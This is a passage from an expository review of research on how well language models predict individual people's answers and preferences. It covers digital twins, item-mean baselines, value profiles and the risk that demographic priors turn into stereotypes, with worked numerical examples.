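In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and asked the twins the same questions. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

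The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. So the twins beat random answers by 0.119, and 0.105 of that required no information about the individual.

Safe guesses score well here, as they did in the brief-or-detailed example. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 scores 0.75.

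A stricter test takes one question at a time and checks whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own averaged 0.20 on this test, compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas. The 500 answers therefore helped the model predict how people differ from one another, but not enough to bring its predictions noticeably closer to their actual answers.

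### The parts of an answer

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee separate a model's ability to predict the average answer to a question from its ability to predict how one person's answer differs from that average. They split each answer into the average, called the item mean, and three parts that differ from person to person. The table shows invented answers from one person, Ana, on a scale from 0 to 100.

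| Question | Item mean | Ana's general tendency | Her question-specific deviation | Noise | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a carbon tax | 60 | +5 | +20 | −3 | 82 |
| Trust in a hiring algorithm | 40 | +5 | −15 | +6 | 36 |
| Willingness to share a news article | 30 | +5 | −5 | −3 | 27 |

Ana tends to give answers 5 points higher than other people do, whatever the question. Even after subtracting those 5 points, she supports a carbon tax more than other people do and is more wary of hiring algorithms. The rest of the difference is noise, which would change if she answered again a month later.

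A program given only the average answer to each question would predict 60, 40 and 30 for Ana and for everyone else. Its predictions for Ana would be off by less than 10 points on average and would have a correlation of 0.98 with her answers across the three questions.

To avoid rewarding this, Ahn, Mao and Lee subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then calculate how much of the remaining variance in the answers the predictions explain. A program that predicts only item means explains none of it. Few earlier studies could have revealed the problem. Of 52 that used language models to stand in for people, only six compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions, and none of those used the item mean as a baseline.

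Ahn, Mao and Lee measured the noise using Twin-2K-500, the dataset from which Peng and colleagues built their twins. About 2,000 people answered some of its questions twice, usually around four weeks apart. On the 49 questions that suited the analysis, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. This fits the earlier finding that people often contradict themselves on hard moral questions.

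Of the 61.2 points that were stable, 54.8 were specific to the question and 6.4 came from people's general tendencies. Someone who knew only these general tendencies, even perfectly, could therefore predict about a tenth of what is predictable about each person.

People could still have general values, because the general tendency is an average over all the questions and mostly captures habits such as picking high numbers. A concern for the environment would raise Ana's support for a carbon tax and lower her support for a new airport. These effects would largely cancel out in her average and appear in the question-specific part instead. That part probably contains many of the effects of a person's values, so it is the important one for an assistant to predict.

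### What language models recover

Ahn, Mao and Lee scored predictions on four datasets. Other researchers had either published the predictions or released the models that produced them. Ahn, Mao and Lee call Peng and colleagues' 19 studies the Megastudy. ANES is an American election survey from 2016, and SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but each dataset has its own scoring rule, so scores can be compared only within a row.

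| Dataset | Questions | People | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance in deviations that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 133 | 1,728 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 49 | 2,057 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 4 | 4,256 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 556 | 55,751 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the item mean is calculated from other participants' answers to the same question, while a model has to estimate the average from its training. In the Megastudy, the model's estimates of these averages were off by 8.6 points on average. An assistant would also lack the item mean for a question nobody has answered before.

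The figures in the last column don't depend on that advantage, and they are all low. The 5.3% for Twin-2K-500 means that the best possible use of its predictions would reduce the typical error from guessing the item mean by about 3%, compared with 38% for perfect knowledge of the stable part.

The little that the models predict is specific to the individual. When Ahn, Mao and Lee replaced each Megastudy participant's predictions with those for someone else in the same study, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of the part of their answers that was specific to each question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that part, rather than all of it, because those answers contained noise too.

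The personas also contained more useful information than the language models used. Ahn, Mao and Lee fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records the personas were based on. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants how each kind of record relates to answers on each question. As with reward factorization, data about other people made the same facts about an individual more useful.

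### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

A longer persona does improve predictions. In the Megastudy, explained variance rose from 0.1% with no information about the person to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. So several hundred answers about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences added about as much as 14 demographic facts.

The figure was lower with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro (2.2% to 3.4%) than with the older GPT-4.1 (4.4%). Instructions to reason step by step did not raise it above 4.4% either. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current ones may do better, but there is no upward trend among those tested.

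Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which tested whether twins could reduce the number of people a researcher has to survey. If twins' answers are 10 points too high for everybody, a small survey of real people is enough to correct them, but that correction can't show who is above average and who is below if the twins' answers don't. In the 12 behavioral studies they reconstructed, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personas improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the amount of surveying needed.

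Fine-tuning (further training on people's real answers) made individual predictions worse. Language models tend to give answers that are too similar from one person to the next. In the Megastudy, their predictions for a typical question had only 63% of the spread of human answers. Fine-tuning raised this to 93%, but the question-specific part that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of variance. In Twin-2K-500, a similar change took it from 5.7 points to 0.5. The fine-tuned models had learned to vary their answers without learning to match them to the right people. An assistant's responses could likewise differ more from user to user while fitting each user less well.

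One reason may be that what a model learns about people's differences from fine-tuning is mostly specific to the questions in its training data. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments in SocSci210 explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in the 40 it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, explained 1.8% in the same 40.

### Why political opinions are easier

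Ten of the Twin-2K-500 questions were about whether people supported particular policies. The model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on these (13.4 of 55.7 points), but less than 1% on 29 questions from other tasks (0.4 of 49.7 points), although people's answers to those were almost as stable. ANES, where all four questions were political, also had the highest explained variance of the four datasets.

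This is probably because the personas record party and ideology, and many political opinions go together. Knowing that someone is a conservative Republican allows a fair guess at their views on taxes, guns and immigration. Nothing in the record is as useful for predicting whether they would trust a hiring algorithm. Ahn, Mao and Lee point out that their comparison can't show whether the personas lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. The regression results suggest that both are partly true.

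*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) found the same divide on Debate.org, an online debating site. Nine fairly small open models predicted whether each of 5,775 users would agree with a new statement. The study compared predictions based on demographic information, such as age, education, religion and political ideology, with predictions based on the positions the user had taken in earlier debates, about 16 on average.

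| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier positions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

The score gives equal weight to predicting agreement and disagreement, and random guessing would score about 50. On politics, religion and society, demographics gave most of the improvement and earlier positions added little. On sports, entertainment, cars and travel, demographics helped little and earlier positions helped more. Combining the two raised the average by only 1.3 points over earlier positions alone, and it lowered accuracy in some categories.

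The average probably understates the value of earlier positions. Malone and colleagues removed any earlier position whose wording was very close to the statement they wanted to predict. This was a reasonable way to keep the test fair, because the site contains many near-duplicate debates, but it also removed the most useful evidence a real assistant might have.

Language models predict people's answers to political questions well from demographics, partly because they can use what they have learned about groups. This can also push their predictions towards stereotypes.

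### Two-hour interviews and the 85% figure

The best-known result in this field appears to contradict all of this. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) reported that its digital twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It picked the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When participants took the survey again, they matched their own first answers 81% of the time, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did themselves.

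Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense because nobody can predict noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of the item mean. Twin-2K-500 used the same kind of ratio and reported about 88% for its twins. When Ahn, Mao and Lee reconstructed that evaluation, the twins scored 89% and the item mean scored 93%. Park and colleagues also reported high correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, as in the 0.98 for Ana, so the correlations could be high even for a model given no information about the individual.

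The study's better evidence is a comparison with twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. These reached 71%, so the interviews added 14 percentage points, or about 11 points of raw accuracy. The revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83% for interviews and 74% for demographics, a gap of 9 points. Even that gain is much larger than the 0.2 points that full personas added to demographics in the Megastudy.

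Subject matter probably explains much of the difference. The interviews covered work, family, race and policing, and the survey asks about many of the same things. The Megastudy asked about new situations that often had no obvious connection to anything in the personas. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tested their twins on five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. The interviews had little to do with these games, and twins given interviews predicted people's choices no more accurately than twins given only demographics.

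About 24 minutes of interview provided more than half of the improvement over demographics. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the transcript, the ratio fell only from 85% to 79%. Adding surveys to the interviews also had a small effect. In the revised version, the two together reached 86%, compared with 83% for interviews alone and 82% for surveys alone.

### Past ratings and written value profiles

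An interview transcript or a list of old answers is long and hard to check. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter description of a person in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a few sentences about the values that seem to explain them. A second, smaller model then uses this value profile to predict the person's other ratings.

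The researchers trained the second model four times: once with no information about the people it had to predict, once with their demographics, once with their value profiles and once with their past ratings. They then tested each version on people who were not in its training data. They measured how informative each description was by how much it raised the probability the model gave to the person's real answers. This is the same idea as counting the bits in an answer, except that it counts only the information the model could use.

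Four of the datasets, covering American political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments, were large enough for firm comparisons. Past ratings were generally the most informative, and the best value profiles kept more than 70% of their information. Profiles were more informative than demographics, except on political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. The moral judgments dataset had no demographics to compare with.

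The information a profile loses is probably mostly about particular questions. The model has to select what to include before the questions are known, so it may leave out the one rating that would have answered the next question. But the person can read the profile and correct it, which they could hardly do with fifty old ratings.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups, each with one shared profile. Two groups kept 51% of the usable information about political opinions and 60% about toxic language. Eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Grouping worked much less well for hate speech and moral judgments. An assistant can place someone in one of two groups after very few answers, so a handful of examples should reveal more about a person's politics than about their moral judgments.

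### Posts on other subjects

Many people have already written a lot that an assistant could read instead of asking them questions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether such text reveals personality. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person would. The models also filled it in without any posts.

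The posts improved predictions in some cases and made no difference or made them worse in others. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an average error of 0.47 without any of the person's writing.

This happened because most of these people scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25. A model that rates everyone as fairly open will be close to right about most of them. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The model made larger errors on the people for whom personalization would have mattered most, and longer extracts from their posts did not reliably reduce the error.

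GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, is now several generations old, so current models may infer more from the same posts. But 870 words of Facebook updates may contain hardly anything about traits such as how organized someone is. In Park and colleagues' study, a similar amount of interview text was useful because the interviewer had asked about relevant subjects.

### Twenty-five well-chosen questions

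Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, started from a short questionnaire instead. They asked 1,079 Americans how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's list. People often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility.

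Each person rated 30 posts and then answered the same 25 calibration questions. The researchers chose these questions by asking 51 other people to rate one set of posts and looking for the main patterns in their disagreements. For each pattern, they picked the combination of post and value that showed it most clearly. The result is close to the fixed list of questions that Keswani and colleagues suggested.

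The table shows how well different sources agreed with an individual's ratings of a post. The measure is a rank correlation across the 19 values, and it tends to be low because many ratings are zero.

| Source of the ratings | Agreement with an individual |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on ratings that people agreed about | 0.294 |
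| The same, adjusted using the individual's 25 answers | 0.334 |

The adjusted model agreed with people considerably more than they agreed with one another. But about three quarters of its improvement over plain GPT-4o (0.129 of 0.169) came from a better estimate of what people in general think, and the rest came from the 25 personal answers. This proportion is similar to those in earlier results, though 0.040 is still a useful gain from questions that take a few minutes to answer.

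The gain might be smaller for a new user. Epstein and colleagues tested the model on new posts but not on new people, and 25 answers are nearly enough to identify someone, so the model may have learned some participants' habits from their other ratings. The study also measured the values people see in a post rather than the values they hold. But for 8 of the 19 values, how much a person cared about the value helped predict how strongly they saw it in other people's posts.

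### The most useful examples

Across these studies, the amount of evidence about a person mattered less than how closely it related to the question. The clearest example is an earlier answer to the same question. In Twin-2K-500, people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.61 after Ahn, Mao and Lee removed the item means. One earlier answer thus explained about 37% of the variance in deviations from those means, compared with 5% for a persona containing hundreds of answers to other questions.

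Even when someone answers the same question twice, the best prediction of the second answer is somewhat closer to the average than the first. With a correlation of 0.61 between the two answers, it keeps 61% of the earlier deviation from the average. If Ana was 22 points above the average on the carbon tax last month, the best guess for today is about 13 points above it.

An assistant rarely gets exactly the same question twice, so it matters how quickly evidence about a person becomes less useful as the questions become less alike. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) had encouraging results when it built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and predicted their answers to 183 other questions from the survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the figure in the Megastudy, even though it used only open models. The questions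 covered the same areas of life as the records used to build the twins, such as work, family and household spending. Some were probably also easier because they asked about facts, and a person's job and income help predict the rest of their household's circumstances.

With the complete records, all three models that Kinzinger and Hartmann tried also made more accurate predictions from a plain list of a person's past answers than from a written summary. As with the value profiles, a summary can leave out the answer that matters most for the next question.

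*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of closeness more directly, using a Dutch survey panel. The researchers gave models a person's background, then added a summary of the person's past answers, and then the individual answers most similar to the questions they wanted to predict. The table shows how often two of the models picked the same answer as the person in one of the two tests.

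| Information about the person | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested |
| Background only | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Background and summary | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus the most similar past answers | 53.1% | 53.4% |

The similar answers helped, but only by about a point. The design may have limited the gain. The past answers came from one-off surveys on particular topics, while the target questions came from the panel's regular surveys on subjects such as health, work and politics, so there may often have been no very similar answers to find. The models also answered questions in batches, with one set of past answers for the whole batch, so an answer highly relevant to one question could be left out in favor of answers loosely relevant to several. Jia and colleagues found the personas most accurate on questions that most people answer alike, where personal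 evidence can add little.

If an assistant has room for only five examples, the best choice is therefore five past decisions about the same kind of task. If it will draft someone's work emails, five emails that the person has corrected should be more useful than their answers to a long personality test. The same emails would be much less useful for predicting what the person wants from medical advice, where the assistant would have to rely mainly on what most people want.

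## When does a starting assumption about a user become a stereotype?

An assistant with no relevant examples from a user has to rely on what most people want. It could instead rely on what people of a similar age, job or writing style want. This can improve the first few answers on average, but it can also mean that some users have to give more evidence than others before the assistant adapts to them.

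### The cost of an unlikely preference

In the brief-or-detailed example, 20% of users want detail, and three detailed picks in a row raise the probability that a new user wants detail to 0.94. Suppose the user seems to belong to a group in which only 2% want detail. The prior odds are then 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 4. Each detailed pick still multiplies the odds by 4, so three picks bring them to 64 to 49, a probability of 0.57.

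| Detailed picks in a row | Estimate if 20% want detail | Estimate if 2% want detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The 0.57 estimate is correct if 2% of the group wants detail. Of 1,000 people in the group, 20 want detail, and about 10 of them will pick the detailed answer all three times. About 8 of the 980 who want brevity will also pick it all three times by mistake, so a little over half of the people who make those three choices want detail.

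The next table shows how many of these 1,000 people get the wrong kind of answer if the assistant sends whichever kind seems more likely to suit them.

| How the assistant decides | Wrong for the 980 who want brevity | Wrong for the 20 who want detail | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers for everyone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Three comparisons and a 2% prior | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Three comparisons and a 50% prior | 102 | 2 | 104 |

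With the accurate prior, the assistant makes the fewest mistakes and is right for 98% of the group. But it is wrong for about half of the people who want detail and for fewer than 1% of those who want brevity. With a 50% prior, it is wrong for about 10% of each, but it makes almost six times as many mistakes overall.

How bad each mistake would be also matters. In an earlier version of the example, giving a brief answer to someone who needed detail was five times as bad as the opposite mistake, so the assistant sent detail whenever the chance that the user wanted it exceeded one in six. An ordinary new user therefore gets detailed answers from the start, while someone from the 2% group gets them only after picking the detailed answer twice in a row. Two people with the same needs are treated differently because of what other people want.

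### Inaccurate priors and stubborn ones

So far the prior has been accurate and properly weighted. Suppose 20% of the group want detail but the developers believe that only 2% do. After two comparisons, an assistant with the correct figure makes 104 mistakes per 1,000 users. With the 2% figure, even two detailed picks don't change the assistant's answer, so it sends everyone brief answers and makes 200 mistakes. A user who wants detail has to make nearly two extra detailed picks to make up for the false figure, but enough evidence will correct the assistant's answer.

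Even an accurate prior works like a stereotype if evidence barely changes it. If each detailed pick multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, a user who started at 2% would need ten detailed picks in a row, instead of three, to get past even odds. Better data about the group would not fix this, because the fault lies in the updating.

### Do language models exaggerate group differences?

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models could predict 1,000 real respondents' answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Profiles listing facts such as age, education and occupation made five of the seven models more accurate. The profiles also pulled the predictions towards the middle of each demographic group. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions were closer to the group's center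 than the person's real answers were for 83.2% of people. If each prediction were replaced with the answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group, that figure would be about 50%.

The 83.2% is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because these profiles contained only group information and the best available guess about anyone was therefore close to the group's center. A program that predicted exactly the center for everyone would score 100%. More worryingly, five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups in the survey. This inaccurate prior makes predictions worse for typical members of a group as well as unusual ones.

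When the researchers replaced the profiles with conversations, the average share of people pulled towards the center fell from 66% to 44%. But GPT-5 had written the users' side of these conversations from the demographic profiles, so they contained little about any particular person's values, and the drop doesn't show that the models had learned about individuals. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate with the conversations than with no information. With 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group centers, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure whether the models moved closer to the person.

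Models also make assumptions about users who have revealed almost nothing about themselves. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, social class, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that guessed mostly described the writer as male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated.

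Lopsided guesses can come from a good prior. If 60% of users lived in cities, someone who had to name the more likely option would answer "urban" every time. The prompt also asked for a guess, which ordinary users don't do. But in a further test, three models' normal answers were slightly more similar to answers written for the gender they had guessed than to answers written for the other gender. This suggests that a guess can affect an answer even when nobody has asked for a guess.

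### When evidence counts for too little

The digital twins described in the previous section were given more than 500 of each person's answers, yet Peng and colleagues found them hardly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of the twins given the fuller data differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers and 0.252 from the real people's answers.

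Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely too heavily on demographics. The distances alone don't prove this, because real answers contain noise that no twin could match, while both sets of twins come from the same language model. The researchers also criticize the twins for varying less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This would be a fault in a simulated population, but the best predictions of individuals should vary less than their answers, because of shrinkage. With a correlation of 0.20 between predictions and answers, the most accurate predictions would have a fifth of the spread of the real answers, and the twins' predictions varied more than that. The item-mean reanalysis is better evidence that the model underused the 500 answers, because a simple regression extracted about twice as much from the same records.

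The extra answers did help the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) provides a clearer case of evidence failing to change an assumption. The study used 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models. In some of them, a user says he is a man and then asks about hobbies, food and drinks that people associate with women. To find out what the models assumed, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's apparent group from a model's internal activity.

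When users had not stated their race, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma about topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Stating an identity reduced the effect of conversation topics but did not remove it. With Meta's Llama, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which the user had stated their gender. Sensible updating would not produce this result, because a person's own statement is much stronger evidence of their gender than a hobby is.

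The effect on the responses users would see was smaller. When users asked for advice or stories that depended on their gender, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

### Names, dialects and topics

Models often do not seem to work out which group a user belongs to and then apply what they have learned about that group, although the term "group prior" suggests that they do. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signaled the user's race or gender through a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation, and also used African American English to signal race. They chose questions whose correct answers did not depend on race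 or gender.

Each cue changed the advice, but different cues for the same group changed it in different ways. The changes had an average correlation of only 0.66 between different cues, compared with 0.98 between Black and White users signaled by the same kind of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the advice more than the group it signaled.

Conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race got the more favorable advice, and the same was true of gender. A single-cue audit would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. *Different Demographic Cues* shows that a developer who tests only names could easily miss a problem with dialect, though it can't establish which cue gives the right answer.

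OLMo 2, one of the three models, never identified the writers of African American English as Black when asked, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its advice than in that of the other two. It seems to have reacted to the wording itself, without guessing the writers' race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise concludes that models don't directly link a user's name or conversation history to the internal representation they use for a stated identity.

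The subject of an earlier conversation can have a similar effect. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) placed real conversations before unrelated requests for advice. When salary suggestions differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Between individual conversations, suggestions differed by as much as $20,000. They were higher for users who had talked about luxury travel and lower for those who had talked about budgets or looking for a job.

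The topics users discussed were the best predictors of the advice, and they partly reflect which groups users belong to. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary suggestions. The models were not good at inferring users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency.

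An assistant could therefore pass a test for demographic bias and still treat people unfairly. A past question about cheap flights is not a good reason for the assistant to suggest a lower salary, especially as the salary requests already described the job and the applicant's experience. No standard audit would check for assumptions about people who ask about cheap flights.

### Recognizing a group and acting on it

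A user's age and gender may be audible in every request to a voice assistant. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on two tasks, using synthetic voices. In one, the model chose between continuations that fit a stereotype about the speaker and ones that did not. In the other, it had to adapt to the speaker on request, for example by choosing between a men's and a women's razor.

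When the voice was the only clue, most models adapted poorly even though they could usually identify the speaker's gender. A written label made them much better at adapting to gender, but it also made them choose stereotypes more often, by 20 percentage points for elderly speakers, 9 for younger adults and 3 to 5 for men and women. From voice alone, Qwen3-Omni recognized elderly speakers 88% of the time and chose the stereotype in 53% of cases, close to an even split, so a voice-only test would have made it look almost unbiased. With a label, it chose the stereotype in 85% of cases.

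### Is it fair to judge people by base rates?

Defenders of group priors can point to the 1,000 users in the second table. Replacing the accurate 2% prior with a 50% one helps 8 people who want detail but gives the wrong kind of answer to 94 more who want brevity. The 50% prior is also an assumption about the group rather than a neutral starting point, and it is false.

Critics reply that the total doesn't show who the mistakes affect. Random mistakes are spread across everyone, but mistakes from a group prior affect people who differ from their group, and will affect the same people repeatedly if every assistant uses similar data. In the digital-twin study, twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, which is some evidence that the burden is uneven.

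Another objection would apply even if the predictions were always right. Karadal and Kekulluoglu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, object that inferring users' backgrounds reduces people to "feature vectors", and point out that users may not know it is happening. Critics of the patient preference predictor raised a similar objection. On this view, a retired man who wants brief answers could reasonably object to getting them only because most retired men want them.

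Taken literally, this objection would rule out almost any prediction about a new user, because every starting assumption comes from other people. It is strongest for groups like race, age and gender, which people can't leave by making different choices. Using a group of users who tend to pick detailed answers is easier to defend, because a user's own choices determine whether they belong to it.

Sometimes a base rate is accurate but should not affect the answer. If women in some occupation asked for lower salaries than men, an assistant could correctly predict what a typical woman would ask for, but suggesting that figure to the next woman would help preserve the gap. A prior about how long an answer someone wants is different, because the assistant predicts the length in order to give people what they want.

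The case for group priors also depends on how much groups differ, and 2% against 20% is an extreme example. In the digital-twin study, demographic facts made predictions only slightly more accurate, so most users would lose little if a model avoided demographic assumptions. Ambilduke and colleagues would use demographics only when the user asks. That seems a reasonable default for most requests, though it would sacrifice more accuracy on political questions, where demographics are more informative.

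### Possible remedies

Developers could instead build priors from clusters of people who give similar answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that clusters based on written value profiles predicted people's ratings better than the best demographic grouping with a similar number of groups. But where demographics were informative, the clusters largely reproduced the demographic groups, even though the method had no access to demographic data. A developer who uses clusters to avoid profiling people by party or religion would therefore still have to check who ends up in each one. Clusters also can't help with a user's first request, because the assistant doesn't yet have any answers it could use to place the user in one.

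Giving more weight to individual evidence helps if a system has been giving it too little, but adds mistakes if the weighting was already right. If an assistant counted each pick twice in the 2% group, two detailed picks would be enough to make it switch to detailed answers. It would switch correctly for about 13 of the 20 people who want detail and wrongly for about 39 of the 980 who want brevity. Developers therefore need to find out whether the prior or the updating is at fault before they change the weights.

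Instructions to ignore a user's identity have had mixed results. In *DAIQ*, telling models to abstain sharply reduced their guesses about users' identities. In the study of conversation topics, telling models not to base advice on the user's characteristics worked only for political questions. It may be easier to stop a model from naming a group than to stop irrelevant details from changing its advice.

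Reporting accuracy for each user would expose failures that an average hides. For example, an assistant could be right for 98% of a group but wrong for half of the members who want detail. With only a few test questions per person, individual scores would be mostly noise, so developers would need to combine results from users whose preferences are unusual in the same way. Random answers would also score well on a measure of how far predictions are from the group's center, so that measure can't replace accuracy.

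Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend letting users see and correct what an assistant assumes about them. Asking the assistant is not enough, because the models in their study almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked directly, even when the probe showed that their internal activity had changed. The researchers managed to steer that activity towards an identity the user had stated. But when the user had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" made the answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

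Correcting the assistant's assumption about a user's group may not be the best approach anyway. A user who tells a voice assistant that she is 75, not 40, may get more stereotyped answers as a result. It would be safer to let her correct the assumed preference directly, by saying that she wants detailed answers. If people who want detail are 50 times as likely to say so as people who don't, that one statement would raise the probability that she wants detail from 2% to 51%, nearly as far as choosing the detailed answer three times in a row would.

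## Do a few choices reveal the value behind them or only a surface feature?

In the brief-or-detailed example, the two answers differed in only one respect, so it was clear what the user was choosing between. Real options differ in many respects, and some of those differences may always occur together. When they do, an assistant can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about why the user made it.

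### Two explanations for the same choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even if that means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to practice family medicine. From these choices, an assistant might learn to recommend doctors who communicate well, whatever their specialty, or to recommend only family doctors, including those who explain very little.

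Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when they vary together, so that the data can't show which one is at work. Suppose each doctor scores 1 or 0 for explaining things and 1 or 0 for practicing family medicine. The patient's choices could reflect a weight of 3 on explaining and 0 on family medicine, or the reverse. In every comparison so far, the chosen doctor scored 1 on both features and the rejected doctor scored 0 on both. The utility gap is therefore 3 under both sets of weights, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each choice a probability of 0.95 in both cases.

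Each choice is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value, whether the assistant sees five choices or 1,000. To tell the explanations apart, the assistant needs a comparison in which the two features favor different doctors. The table also includes a patient who cares equally about both features.

| Weights on explaining and on family medicine | Picks a family doctor who explains over a specialist who doesn't | Picks a specialist who explains over a family doctor who doesn't | Picks a family doctor who explains over a specialist who explains |
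|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 0 and 3 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 95% | 50% | 82% |

The comparison in the third column separates the first two patients well. If theirs were the only possible weights and both were equally likely beforehand, seeing the patient choose the specialist would raise the probability that the patient cares about explanations from 50% to 95%. If all three patients were equally likely, the same choice would leave a 64% probability for the patient who cares about explanations, 3% for the one who cares only about the specialty, and 33% for the one who cares about both. The assistant could then nearly rule out the second patient but not the third.

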